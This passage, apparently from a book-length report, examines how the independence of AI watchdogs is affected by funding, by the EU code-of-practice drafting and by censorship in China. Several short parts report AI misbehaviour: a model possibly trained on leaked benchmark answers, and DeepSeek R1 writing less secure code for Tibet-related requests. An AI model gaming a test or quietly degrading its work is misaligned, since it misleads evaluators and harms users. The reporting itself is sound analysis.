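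*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) backs the bill and presents it as building on the company's work on the ballot measure. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the negotiations were sometimes heated and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Companies therefore helped shape the law, but legislators wrote it, and advocates left out of the January deal could press them.

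Forlini calls OpenAI's support an abrupt change. A year earlier the company had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group started in August 2025 and has raised over $140 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir. It opposes state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of them would hold back American companies, and has separate committees for Republican and Democratic primaries.

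Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action to campaign for AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and announced the gift, but nonprofits such as Public First Action can usually keep their donors private, while super PACs must report theirs to the Federal Election Commission. Both kinds of group can influence which lawmakers are elected, and watchdogs need lawmakers to act on their findings.

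### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

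OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the test, and could see nearly all of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the institute had made a mistake and should have insisted on telling contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

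If a company has the answers, its model's score may reflect memory instead of ability, so Epoch held back the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model solves 40% of the problems whose answers the company has but only 10% of equally difficult ones whose answers the company lacks, the company has probably trained on the answers. Outsiders can infer this without inspecting the training data. In early 2026 Epoch made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The model did better on the ones that OpenAI had not seen.

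Epoch also published a result that embarrassed its funder. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap does not prove the December claim false, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model. But if Epoch had wanted to please OpenAI, it would have had little reason to publish the lower figure, so the evidence that the money distorted its findings is weak. The secrecy did distort the contributors' choice, since some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI had they known.

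### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. It uses public records on computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the AI professors who disclosed their funding, more than half had received money from large technology companies. These four famous departments do not represent the whole field, and the study counted even a single old fellowship as a tie. It also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

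*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) later examined a larger sample, about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. This is much lower than the Abdallas' figure because it measures funding per paper rather than over a researcher's career. A professor with a company grant may write ten papers and acknowledge the company in only one.

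Neither study measured whether funding influenced results. The best evidence of such influence comes from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of trials on the same kind of question. A 2017 review by the Cochrane network, which pools medical studies, found that trials sponsored by a drug's or device's manufacturer reported favourable results about 27% more often than other trials. AI research has no comparable body of evidence, partly because researchers rarely test the same claim in enough separate studies.

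Money can also influence which questions researchers ask. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that half of the studies in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that most of those studies did not disclose them. Researchers with ties were less likely to study the effects of a platform's own features. Companies may have chosen researchers who already preferred other subjects, so the pattern does not prove that money changed what researchers chose to study. Either way, the public would miss out on research about those features.

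### One large donor

Philanthropic funders could have this effect too. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been by far the largest philanthropic funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI. It has also supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

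Critics see an ideological network in this. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers across Washington. Some critics argued that these advisers drew attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the rules they favoured would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of those companies, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

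The grantees reply that the money does not determine their conclusions. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and its fellows work for their host offices. Tarbell says its donors have no say over its fellows' stories. Many of the researchers also worried about catastrophic risks before anyone paid them, and an organisation that believes a danger is neglected will naturally fund people who want to study it.

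That reply is convincing about individuals but does not fully answer the charge. If one donor supplies most of a small field's money, the donor's priorities determine which groups survive, even if every researcher is honest. Someone who thinks the field exaggerates catastrophic risk has fewer places to apply. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is as reckless as its competitors might also wonder how the donor would react, though groups funded by Coefficient Giving have published severe criticism of Anthropic.

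The OpenAI Foundation could become a larger donor than Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 its People-First AI Fund awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community nonprofits. The fund had invited applications that autumn, while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to allow OpenAI's restructuring. Applicants that wanted to criticise the restructuring had a reason to hesitate, although no one has shown that any group kept quiet. Recipients may also struggle to see the foundation's money as separate from the company's, because the two have nearly the same board.

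Common Sense Media is the clearest test of how such a tie affects a watchdog. The foundation's money did not soften the group's verdict on ChatGPT's teenage mode. The group had made its concessions in January, while negotiating with an opponent that could afford a long campaign.

### Payments to news publishers

AI companies pay publishers for the right to use their articles to train models and answer questions. OpenAI has deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Vox Media, The Washington Post and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported in 2024 that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI and Microsoft have also paid for AI projects in local newsrooms through nonprofits such as the Lenfest Institute. Other publishers have a financial interest in opposing AI companies. The New York Times is suing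 OpenAI over copyright, though it has also licensed its articles to Amazon.

Axios ends its article on the January deal by disclosing that OpenAI has access to part of its archive, helped pay for its expansion into four cities and provides it with AI tools. It adds that it has editorial independence. This disclosure gives readers enough to judge the article for themselves. Some publishers give less detail, and some mention a deal only in articles about the AI company concerned, so a reader of a story about Google's models would not learn that the publisher takes money from OpenAI.

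These payments have not prevented damaging coverage of OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal published its Tumbler Ridge story almost two years into the News Corp deal. Reporters at large papers do not negotiate the licences, and many would resign or complain publicly if a manager killed a story to protect one. A small site that gets a fifth of its income from one AI company is more vulnerable to this pressure. Its editor might decide not to start an investigation, without anyone outside the site knowing.

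### Disclosure, refusal, pooled funds and public money

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it works only if it comes before people have to decide. Epoch's mathematicians needed to know about OpenAI's funding before they wrote the problems, and the child-safety groups needed to know before they signed. A funder can require silence by contract, as OpenAI did with Epoch, so a watchdog has to reject that term at the start. Disclosure can also expose small donors to retaliation by a company or government. A group can reasonably name everyone who gives more than, say, 5% of its budget and keep the rest private.

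Refusing company money removes the most direct pressure on a watchdog. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, and EPIC says individual supporters fund its work. But a watchdog that refuses company money needs another funder, and in AI safety that funder has often been Coefficient Giving.

In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to an international research network on children and AI, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Pooled funds put several donors' money under one manager so that no grantee depends on a single donor. Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced one called Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years. How well this protects grantees depends on who runs the pool. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created with several philanthropists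 in 2023, began under an independent administrator, but that administrator closed in 2025 and the companies' industry association took over.

Public money frees researchers from companies and billionaires, but politicians can take it away. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation, the subject that had led to the Stanford Internet Observatory's subpoena. That summer Congress took back money it had already approved for public broadcasting. LAist, the Los Angeles public radio station that published the advocates' objections to OpenAI's ballot measure, lost $1.7 million a year and is asking its readers to replace it.

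## Civil society in the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice

A watchdog that takes no money from companies or governments can still lose its independence by joining a process they run. Hundreds of organisations faced that risk in 2024, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited them to help draft a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

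### Selznick's two kinds of co-optation

The American sociologist Philip Selznick analysed the danger in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government had set up the agency in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity and fertiliser in a poor region, and the agency prided itself on working with local people. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

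Sometimes an organisation has to share power with outsiders because they can damage it. Selznick called this informal co-optation, since neither side has a reason to publicise it. The Tennessee Valley Authority needed allies against its political enemies, so it handed its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges and the farm lobby behind them then steered the programme toward better-off farmers and against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor ones.

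In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy or help with its work gives outsiders committee seats and tasks but keeps the decisions. Local farmers' associations, for example, helped to run the authority's fertiliser programme and shared the outward signs of power, but had little say in its policy. Selznick did not think this required cynical officials, and many at the authority believed in grass-roots democracy. *Power Plays*, a later history of the authority, puts more weight on political conflict and "ruthless domination".

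### Who could speak to the chairs

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act states these duties broadly, and the code of practice spells them out. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

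The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. Yoshua Bengio led one group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led another. Almost 1,000 people and organisations took part. They had 14 days to comment on the first draft in November 2024, 27 days to comment on the second over Christmas, and 19 days to comment on the third in March 2025.

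Companies that develop models also met the chairs in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. Other participants in the drafting could not attend and, according to sources, never received the minutes they had been promised. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked, and officials usually took the top ten. They could post emojis but could not speak or post comments. The head of the European Writers' Council, who had asked in vain for a list of participants, copied down names from her screen to look for allies. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, where officials said that only minor changes were still possible.

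Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied partly on anonymous insiders, but the chairs also listed the provider workshops among the features of the process. There was a case for holding them, since developers would have to apply the code and knew best what was technically feasible. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, welcomed the openness of the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called it a possible compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

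Another concern was that consultants who prepared the meetings and summarised comments had ties to technology companies. One, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft while working on the code, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google and Meta as paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties were not illegal and were not automatically a conflict of interest, but could still be a political problem.

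### Three provisions, four texts

The Commission published each draft, so anyone can follow what happened to the provisions that civil society cared about most.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must treat it as a systemic risk | Same, but not for deliberate misuse | Optional | Not on the fixed list, but an example in a required search for further risks |
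| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only in specified cases | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is as safe as a comparable one or no qualified tester can be found |
| Publishing safety frameworks and reports | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Only where needed to assess or reduce risks | Summaries, only where needed to assess or reduce risks |

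Google and Microsoft had asked EU governments, in identical wording, to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. They had a legal argument, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow, because the Act itself gives harmful bias as an example of such a risk.

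The third draft also left privacy and child sexual abuse material on the optional list. Participants in the drafting protested jointly to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Members of the European Parliament urged her to reject the code "if necessary", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

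The final code has a fixed list of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Discrimination did not return to that list, but developers must also search systematically for other systemic risks, and the code gives discrimination, privacy and child abuse material as examples. The third draft had asked them to check for such risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities. The protests probably explain part of this change. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, claimed "important provisions on fundamental rights" as a success, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The developer still decides whether discrimination by its own model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

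The chairs weighed the two sides openly on outside testing. In boxes added to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they explained that developers feared having to get approval before every release and doubted that there were enough qualified testers. Some respondents wanted testing to be voluntary, while others wanted strict, mandatory tests. The chairs kept the testing requirement but limited it to certain cases, and said that a company could disagree with its testers. Industry bodies still called the third draft's version "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

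Civil society and researchers did better on testing after release. The second draft included a safe harbour like one Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed, and the chairs noted that few respondents had objected. The final code bars signatories from retaliating against independent testers who follow certain rules. The second draft's performance indicators had also suggested that testers should get access within 30 days of asking and be free to publish after 60 days' notice, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all performance indicators.

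The outsiders mostly lost on public disclosure. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) provided for publication of companies' safety frameworks and reports, though it also included a question about whether some disclosures might increase risks. By March CAIDP, a US policy centre that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the transparency rules obliged developers to publish only their "contact details". Under the final code, developers give detailed documentation to the AI Office on request, and to companies that build on their models. Journalists and academics get only the summaries, and only when the condition in the table applies.

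### The companies' case and their signatures

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, and Google and Microsoft also argued that the code went beyond the Act. European companies made similar complaints. Their message, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), was that both the Act and the code "go too far". Some criticism from respondents improved the text. The first draft required a company's safety report to the AI Office to match what the company had used internally for its decision. Respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving staff research into risks, much as Meta's lawyers reportedly did after Haugen's disclosures, and the chairs removed the requirement.

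The Commission's priorities had also changed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes a new aim to make Europe a leading AI continent, partly by cutting red tape. Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". The US government also pressed the Commission in a letter, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

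The Commission would have been embarrassed if no major developer had signed the voluntary code, so the companies could put pressure on it by threatening not to sign. Charities had no such leverage. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claim that near the end the Commission gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz, a Commission director until 2025, knows the institution well, but the article offers no evidence for the claim. The two also argue that the Commission could have made the code the official standard without any signatures. If so, it had more bargaining power than it used.

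In Selznick's terms, the Commission co-opted the companies informally, by letting them influence the substance of the code. It treated civil society in a way closer to formal co-optation, since the groups read drafts at short notice and their presence let the Commission call the process inclusive. Selznick's category doesn't fit perfectly, because mandatory outside testing survived although some respondents had wanted it to be voluntary. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, called the final code "a significant step" but criticised the "closed-doors process" with industry.

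OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had complained most loudly, refused to sign despite the concessions, saying that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, walked out during the drafting. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying, "they get to rubber stamp it", but that leaving might lower even the minimum standards.

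### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left a different forum, the Partnership on AI, in October 2020. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had founded it in 2016 to develop good practice with outsiders. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits and other civic groups. Access Now had joined about a year before leaving, and its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* warned that ethical principles were only a first step toward binding rules.

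In its resignation letter, Access Now (2020) wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership ever to support one.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reports that she pointed to companies' participation in a contest to detect faked videos. She also said that work on fairness had influenced several members, but would not name them. She explained that the Partnership had taken no position on face recognition because it chose subjects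 on which it could have the most effect.

More patience could not have settled that disagreement, because the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold face recognition, and the ACLU and Amnesty International, which campaigned against it. A body that works by consensus will usually take no position on such a question, however many nonprofits belong to it. The ACLU still supported bans while it was a member. The Partnership did take a stand against algorithms that help decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial.

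### Outside the AI summits

When the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter calling it a closed-door event that marginalised the people and workers AI affects most. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi.

India's AI Impact Summit was open to many more people. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives a figure of 600,000 participants but notes criticism that organisers physically excluded civil society. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald, says most attendees could not get into the programme on the main day, which left no time for dissent. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) said that strong civil society involvement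 was "woefully absent from the start".

The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes how the alliance of companies, academics, investors and rights groups brought civil society experts to New Delhi and held preparatory meetings from Buenos Aires to Cape Town. The alliance's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) finds that the summits have brought subjects such as equity into the discussion and that India created new ways to participate, but that groups other than governments and companies have had little influence on the results.

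The AI Now Institute (2026), a US research group critical of the industry, argues that summits make voluntary promises look respectable and so create "the illusion of progress". On that view, a seat in the main hall would have been of little use. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, but it binds none of them, whereas the EU's code influences how a regulator applies a law.

### Before accepting an invitation

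Participants in drafting the EU code could publish their disagreements, and several did. But the chairs' notes mostly attributed views to "providers" or "other stakeholders", so readers can't tell from them who opposed what. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its papers. In either case, a group would be safer with a written right to attach its objections to the final document.

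Civil society can also ask to see every draft when the companies do. All participants saw the code's three published drafts, but if Nemitz and Oueslati are right, only a few companies saw the most important draft, the last one before the code was final.

A civil society group should be able to leave a process easily. Access Now left the Partnership on AI by writing a letter, but leaving would have been harder if the Partnership had been paying Access Now's staff. A group should also consider when to leave, because an organiser minds a resignation most while it still needs the group's name to show that the process is inclusive.

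The effect of taking part is the hardest thing to establish. Before joining, a group can write down two or three changes it wants, then look for them in each draft. An anti-discrimination group would have found the clause it wanted in the first two drafts of the code, lost it in March 2025 and found weaker wording in July. Researchers who wanted protection for outside testers would have found much of what they asked for. Because the Commission published the drafts, groups that stayed outside could make the same comparison and protest, as the members of parliament did. Joining was worth the staff time only if comments and meetings changed the text more than an open letter would have.

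## Scrutiny of AI in China and Russia

In China the Communist Party decides which criticism may be published. Critics there lack the freedom that Access Now had to explain publicly why it left the Partnership on AI, or that groups outside the EU's drafting process had to attack every draft of the code. Even so, in September 2020 a magazine owned by a state publishing house set off a public outcry against the algorithms used by the country's two largest food-delivery companies.

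### Renwu and the delivery riders

The magazine Renwu spent six months investigating delivery platforms and interviewed dozens of riders, company employees and academics. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) translates the investigation into English. Meituan and Ele.me, which shared almost 98% of the delivery market, used software that gave riders a deadline for each order and fined those who missed it. Some recommended routes ran against traffic or through walls.

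The software also learned from the riders' own speed. Suppose it allows 40 minutes for a trip, and riders who run red lights finish in 33. It then treats 33 minutes as possible and allows the next rider 36. He has to run red lights too, and the software uses his time to cut the limit again. The average delivery time was ten minutes shorter in 2019 than in 2017, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*.

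Both companies responded the next day. Meituan promised riders an extra eight minutes. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five or ten minutes longer, which many readers saw as passing the company's problem to its customers. One commenter expected riders to use the extra minutes to take more orders.

State media joined in the criticism. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, argue that the timing helped, because the government was turning against its technology companies and would soon fine Meituan $530 million in an antitrust case. They doubt that any official ordered the article. In July 2021 seven government bodies told delivery platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate" algorithm rather than the "strictest algorithm". A month later the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, including a provision on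 software that assigns work. The article cannot explain the whole campaign, which the government was already planning, but it is the best explanation for why the rules cover riders.

China's final rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Article 20, as translated in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. Breaches of some other articles carry a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), but for Article 20 the rules only refer officials to other laws. The rules also require companies to spread "positive energy" and forbid them to use algorithms to influence public opinion. Platforms must file a description and a self-assessment of certain algorithms with the regulator, and the public can read a short version. In its entry, the delivery platform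 Meituan claims that it calculates four delivery times and shows the longest.

Deadlines remained a problem for years. In August 2025 Meituan promised to stop fining riders for lateness by the end of that year, and both it and Taobao's delivery service have since abolished the fines. City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders* reports that late riders lose points instead, and that a low score can lead to worse orders or suspension. In May 2026 the party and the government issued further rules that require apps to log riders off after a set number of hours. Platforms in parts of Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, did not begin to exclude time spent waiting at red lights from riders' delivery times until that July, according to *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

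The official trade union federation, which answers to the party, announced the end of the fines and has negotiated agreements with 18 platform companies. The authorities treated riders who organised independently very differently. Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing, built a network of 16 chat groups with 14,000 members. In February 2021 he posted a video showing that Ele.me's app stopped sending orders to riders who were close to earning a holiday bonus. Police arrested him that month for "picking quarrels and provoking troubles", an offence that carries up to five years in prison (Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021)).

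When friends raised almost $20,000 for Chen's lawyers, state security officers warned them not to help him, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2021). Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told the station that Chen was in effect acting as a union organiser, which is "a red line for the Chinese government". He was apparently freed in January 2022. His complaint about Ele.me's software was narrower and easier to check than Renwu's, but he had the support of 14,000 riders.

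Censors also limited what the magazine Renwu could publish. In March 2020 they removed its interview with a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues about the coronavirus.

### A wildlife park, a housing compound and the subway

Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a wildlife park in April 2019 and agreed to enter with his fingerprint. In October the park texted him that only visitors who let it scan their faces could come in. He sued, and Chinese media called the case the country's first lawsuit over face recognition. Posts about it on Weibo, a service similar to X, drew more than 100 million views.

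In November 2020 a court found that the park had broken its contract, awarded Guo 1,038 yuan (about $158) and ordered the park to delete his facial data (Du 2020, *Park in Hangzhou found guilty of breach of contract*, in the state-run Global Times). In April 2021 a higher court ordered it to delete his fingerprints as well. Because the judges held that Guo had never consented to face scans, they did not have to decide whether the park needed the scans or could turn away other visitors who refused them. State media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". Guo disagreed, telling a seminar that a ruling which only deleted his own data was "basically a waste of paper" (Sixth Tone, *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*).

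Other institutions went further than Guo's judges. That March, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights show exposed shops that secretly scanned customers' faces, and prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen began a case against housing compounds. From August 2021, the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who objected when a property manager made face scans the only way into their building. National rules followed in 2025. Guo's suit was one of several pressures behind these changes, most of which did not benefit him personally. The restrictions rarely apply to the police, who run the largest systems.

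Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won a similar dispute without going to court. In March 2020 posters in her building's lifts asked residents to register their faces for a new entry system. She objected in the residents' chat group and sent legal letters to the managers and the neighbourhood committee. Renwu published an account of the dispute in December, and TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020) summarises it.

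Unlike Guo, Lao also criticised the state. In an essay in October 2019 she opposed a plan to scan passengers' faces in the Beijing subway and warned that the government effectively has any personal data that a company holds. The essay was widely shared. In May 2022 censors deleted her post about the surveillance that officials had set up to control the pandemic, and she posted again two days later. That September, a month before a party congress, her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was empty. Nobody has established who emptied it, and she declined to comment (Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*).

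In July 2024 the police ministry and the internet regulator proposed a national internet ID, which would let people log in to many services with one number tied to their face and identity card. The government said it would keep personal data from companies. Lao wrote that its real purpose was to control what individuals say online. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) reports that Weibo suspended her account and permanently suspended a philosophy professor's account after he or she had also written a critical essay. The ID system took effect in July 2025.

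Lao kept her post at Tsinghua and was writing on Weibo again by late 2025. Her standing may have protected her, since she had worked for a year in the national prosecutor's office and helped draft legal guidance for the courts. People without such connections face harsher punishment than a suspended account. CECC's *Freedom of Expression* (2024), a report from a US congressional commission, cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the world's detained journalists are in Chinese jails.

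The government sometimes lets people criticise local officials as well as companies. In June 2022, people who had lost access to savings in rural banks travelled to Zhengzhou to protest and found that their health codes had turned red. The codes, shown on a phone app, rated infection risk, and a red one barred its holder from trains and buildings. The depositors posted screenshots, commentators in the state press called for an inquiry, and the city admitted that officials had turned more than 1,300 people's codes red. It punished five officials. The party could treat this as misconduct by subordinates, whereas Lao was objecting to a plan by two national ministries.

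### Reading the police's software

Nobody in China could have published a similar investigation of Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Foreign researchers seldom get in, and residents who talk to them risk detention. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch, an international group based in New York, relied instead on a copy of a phone app that Xinjiang police used. It had Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, reverse-engineer the app to find out what tasks it assigned to officers.

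The app fed a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people for investigation. Officers had to enter details such as a person's blood type, height and the colour of their car. The code marked 36 types of people for attention and treated lawful behaviour as suspicious, including using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having a phone with any of 51 internet tools, many of them foreign messaging apps.

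A program's code is hard to dismiss as rumour because another engineer with the same copy can check it. But the code shows only what the designers wanted officers to record, not how often a flag led to detention. Six months later, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published secret government documents containing some of that information. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", their name for the camps. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication".

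In December 2020, IPVM, an American publication about the surveillance industry funded by subscriptions, and The Washington Post described a test report that IPVM had found on the website of the Chinese company Huawei. The report was marked confidential, but anyone could open it. It showed that in 2018 Huawei had tested face recognition from Megvii, whose software's errors on dark-skinned women Buolamwini and Gebru had measured in the United States. One of the functions that passed was a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei removed the file after the reporters asked about it. It said that this was only a test with no real-world use, and Megvii said that its products were not designed to single out ethnic groups.

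Neither answer explains why the alarm was tested if nobody wanted it, though the file does not show that any police force bought it. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei two days later. Within weeks IPVM found that the e-commerce company Alibaba had advertised a similar function on its cloud service, and Alibaba removed it.

### Leaks and downloads

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a database that a security researcher had found open on a server hosted by the Chinese company Baidu. It held 133,000 pieces of text for a system that uses a language model to find posts to censor. The system's instructions gave the highest priority to politics, social life and the military, and the examples included a complaint about corrupt police. Older censorship software searches for forbidden words, so users evade it with puns and allusions, but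 a language model can recognise the complaint behind them. The owner's name was not in the database. Its stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term the Chinese Communist Party uses for propaganda and censorship. This suggests, but does not prove, that the customer was the government.

That September, AP reported that American companies including IBM had for years sold Chinese police the technology for predictive policing. It drew on a larger leak, of emails and databases from the Chinese surveillance company Landasoft, and on government and corporate papers. Companies that replied said they had obeyed export laws, which may be true, since the laws allowed such sales for much of that time.

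Leaks depend on luck, but outsiders can test many of the best Chinese language models whenever they like because the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. METR and Redwood Research could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack even while working in OpenAI's offices, but a student can run a model from DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, without asking permission. DeepSeek can't cut off her access or see what she is testing.

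Running the model separately also shows where censorship takes place. DeepSeek's own app sometimes began an answer on a forbidden subject and then erased it because of a filter in the app. A downloaded copy has no such filter, so any remaining refusals come from the model's training. Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models, and reported in 2026 that the Chinese models refused much more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. Chinese law requires models to refuse some questions. Under a 2024 national standard, developers are to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

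CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when a request mentioned nothing sensitive, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage. Jan Betley and colleagues had found something comparable in GPT-4o, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour caused others. Researchers cannot settle the question from the finished model alone, because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

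### Who can check the foreign findings

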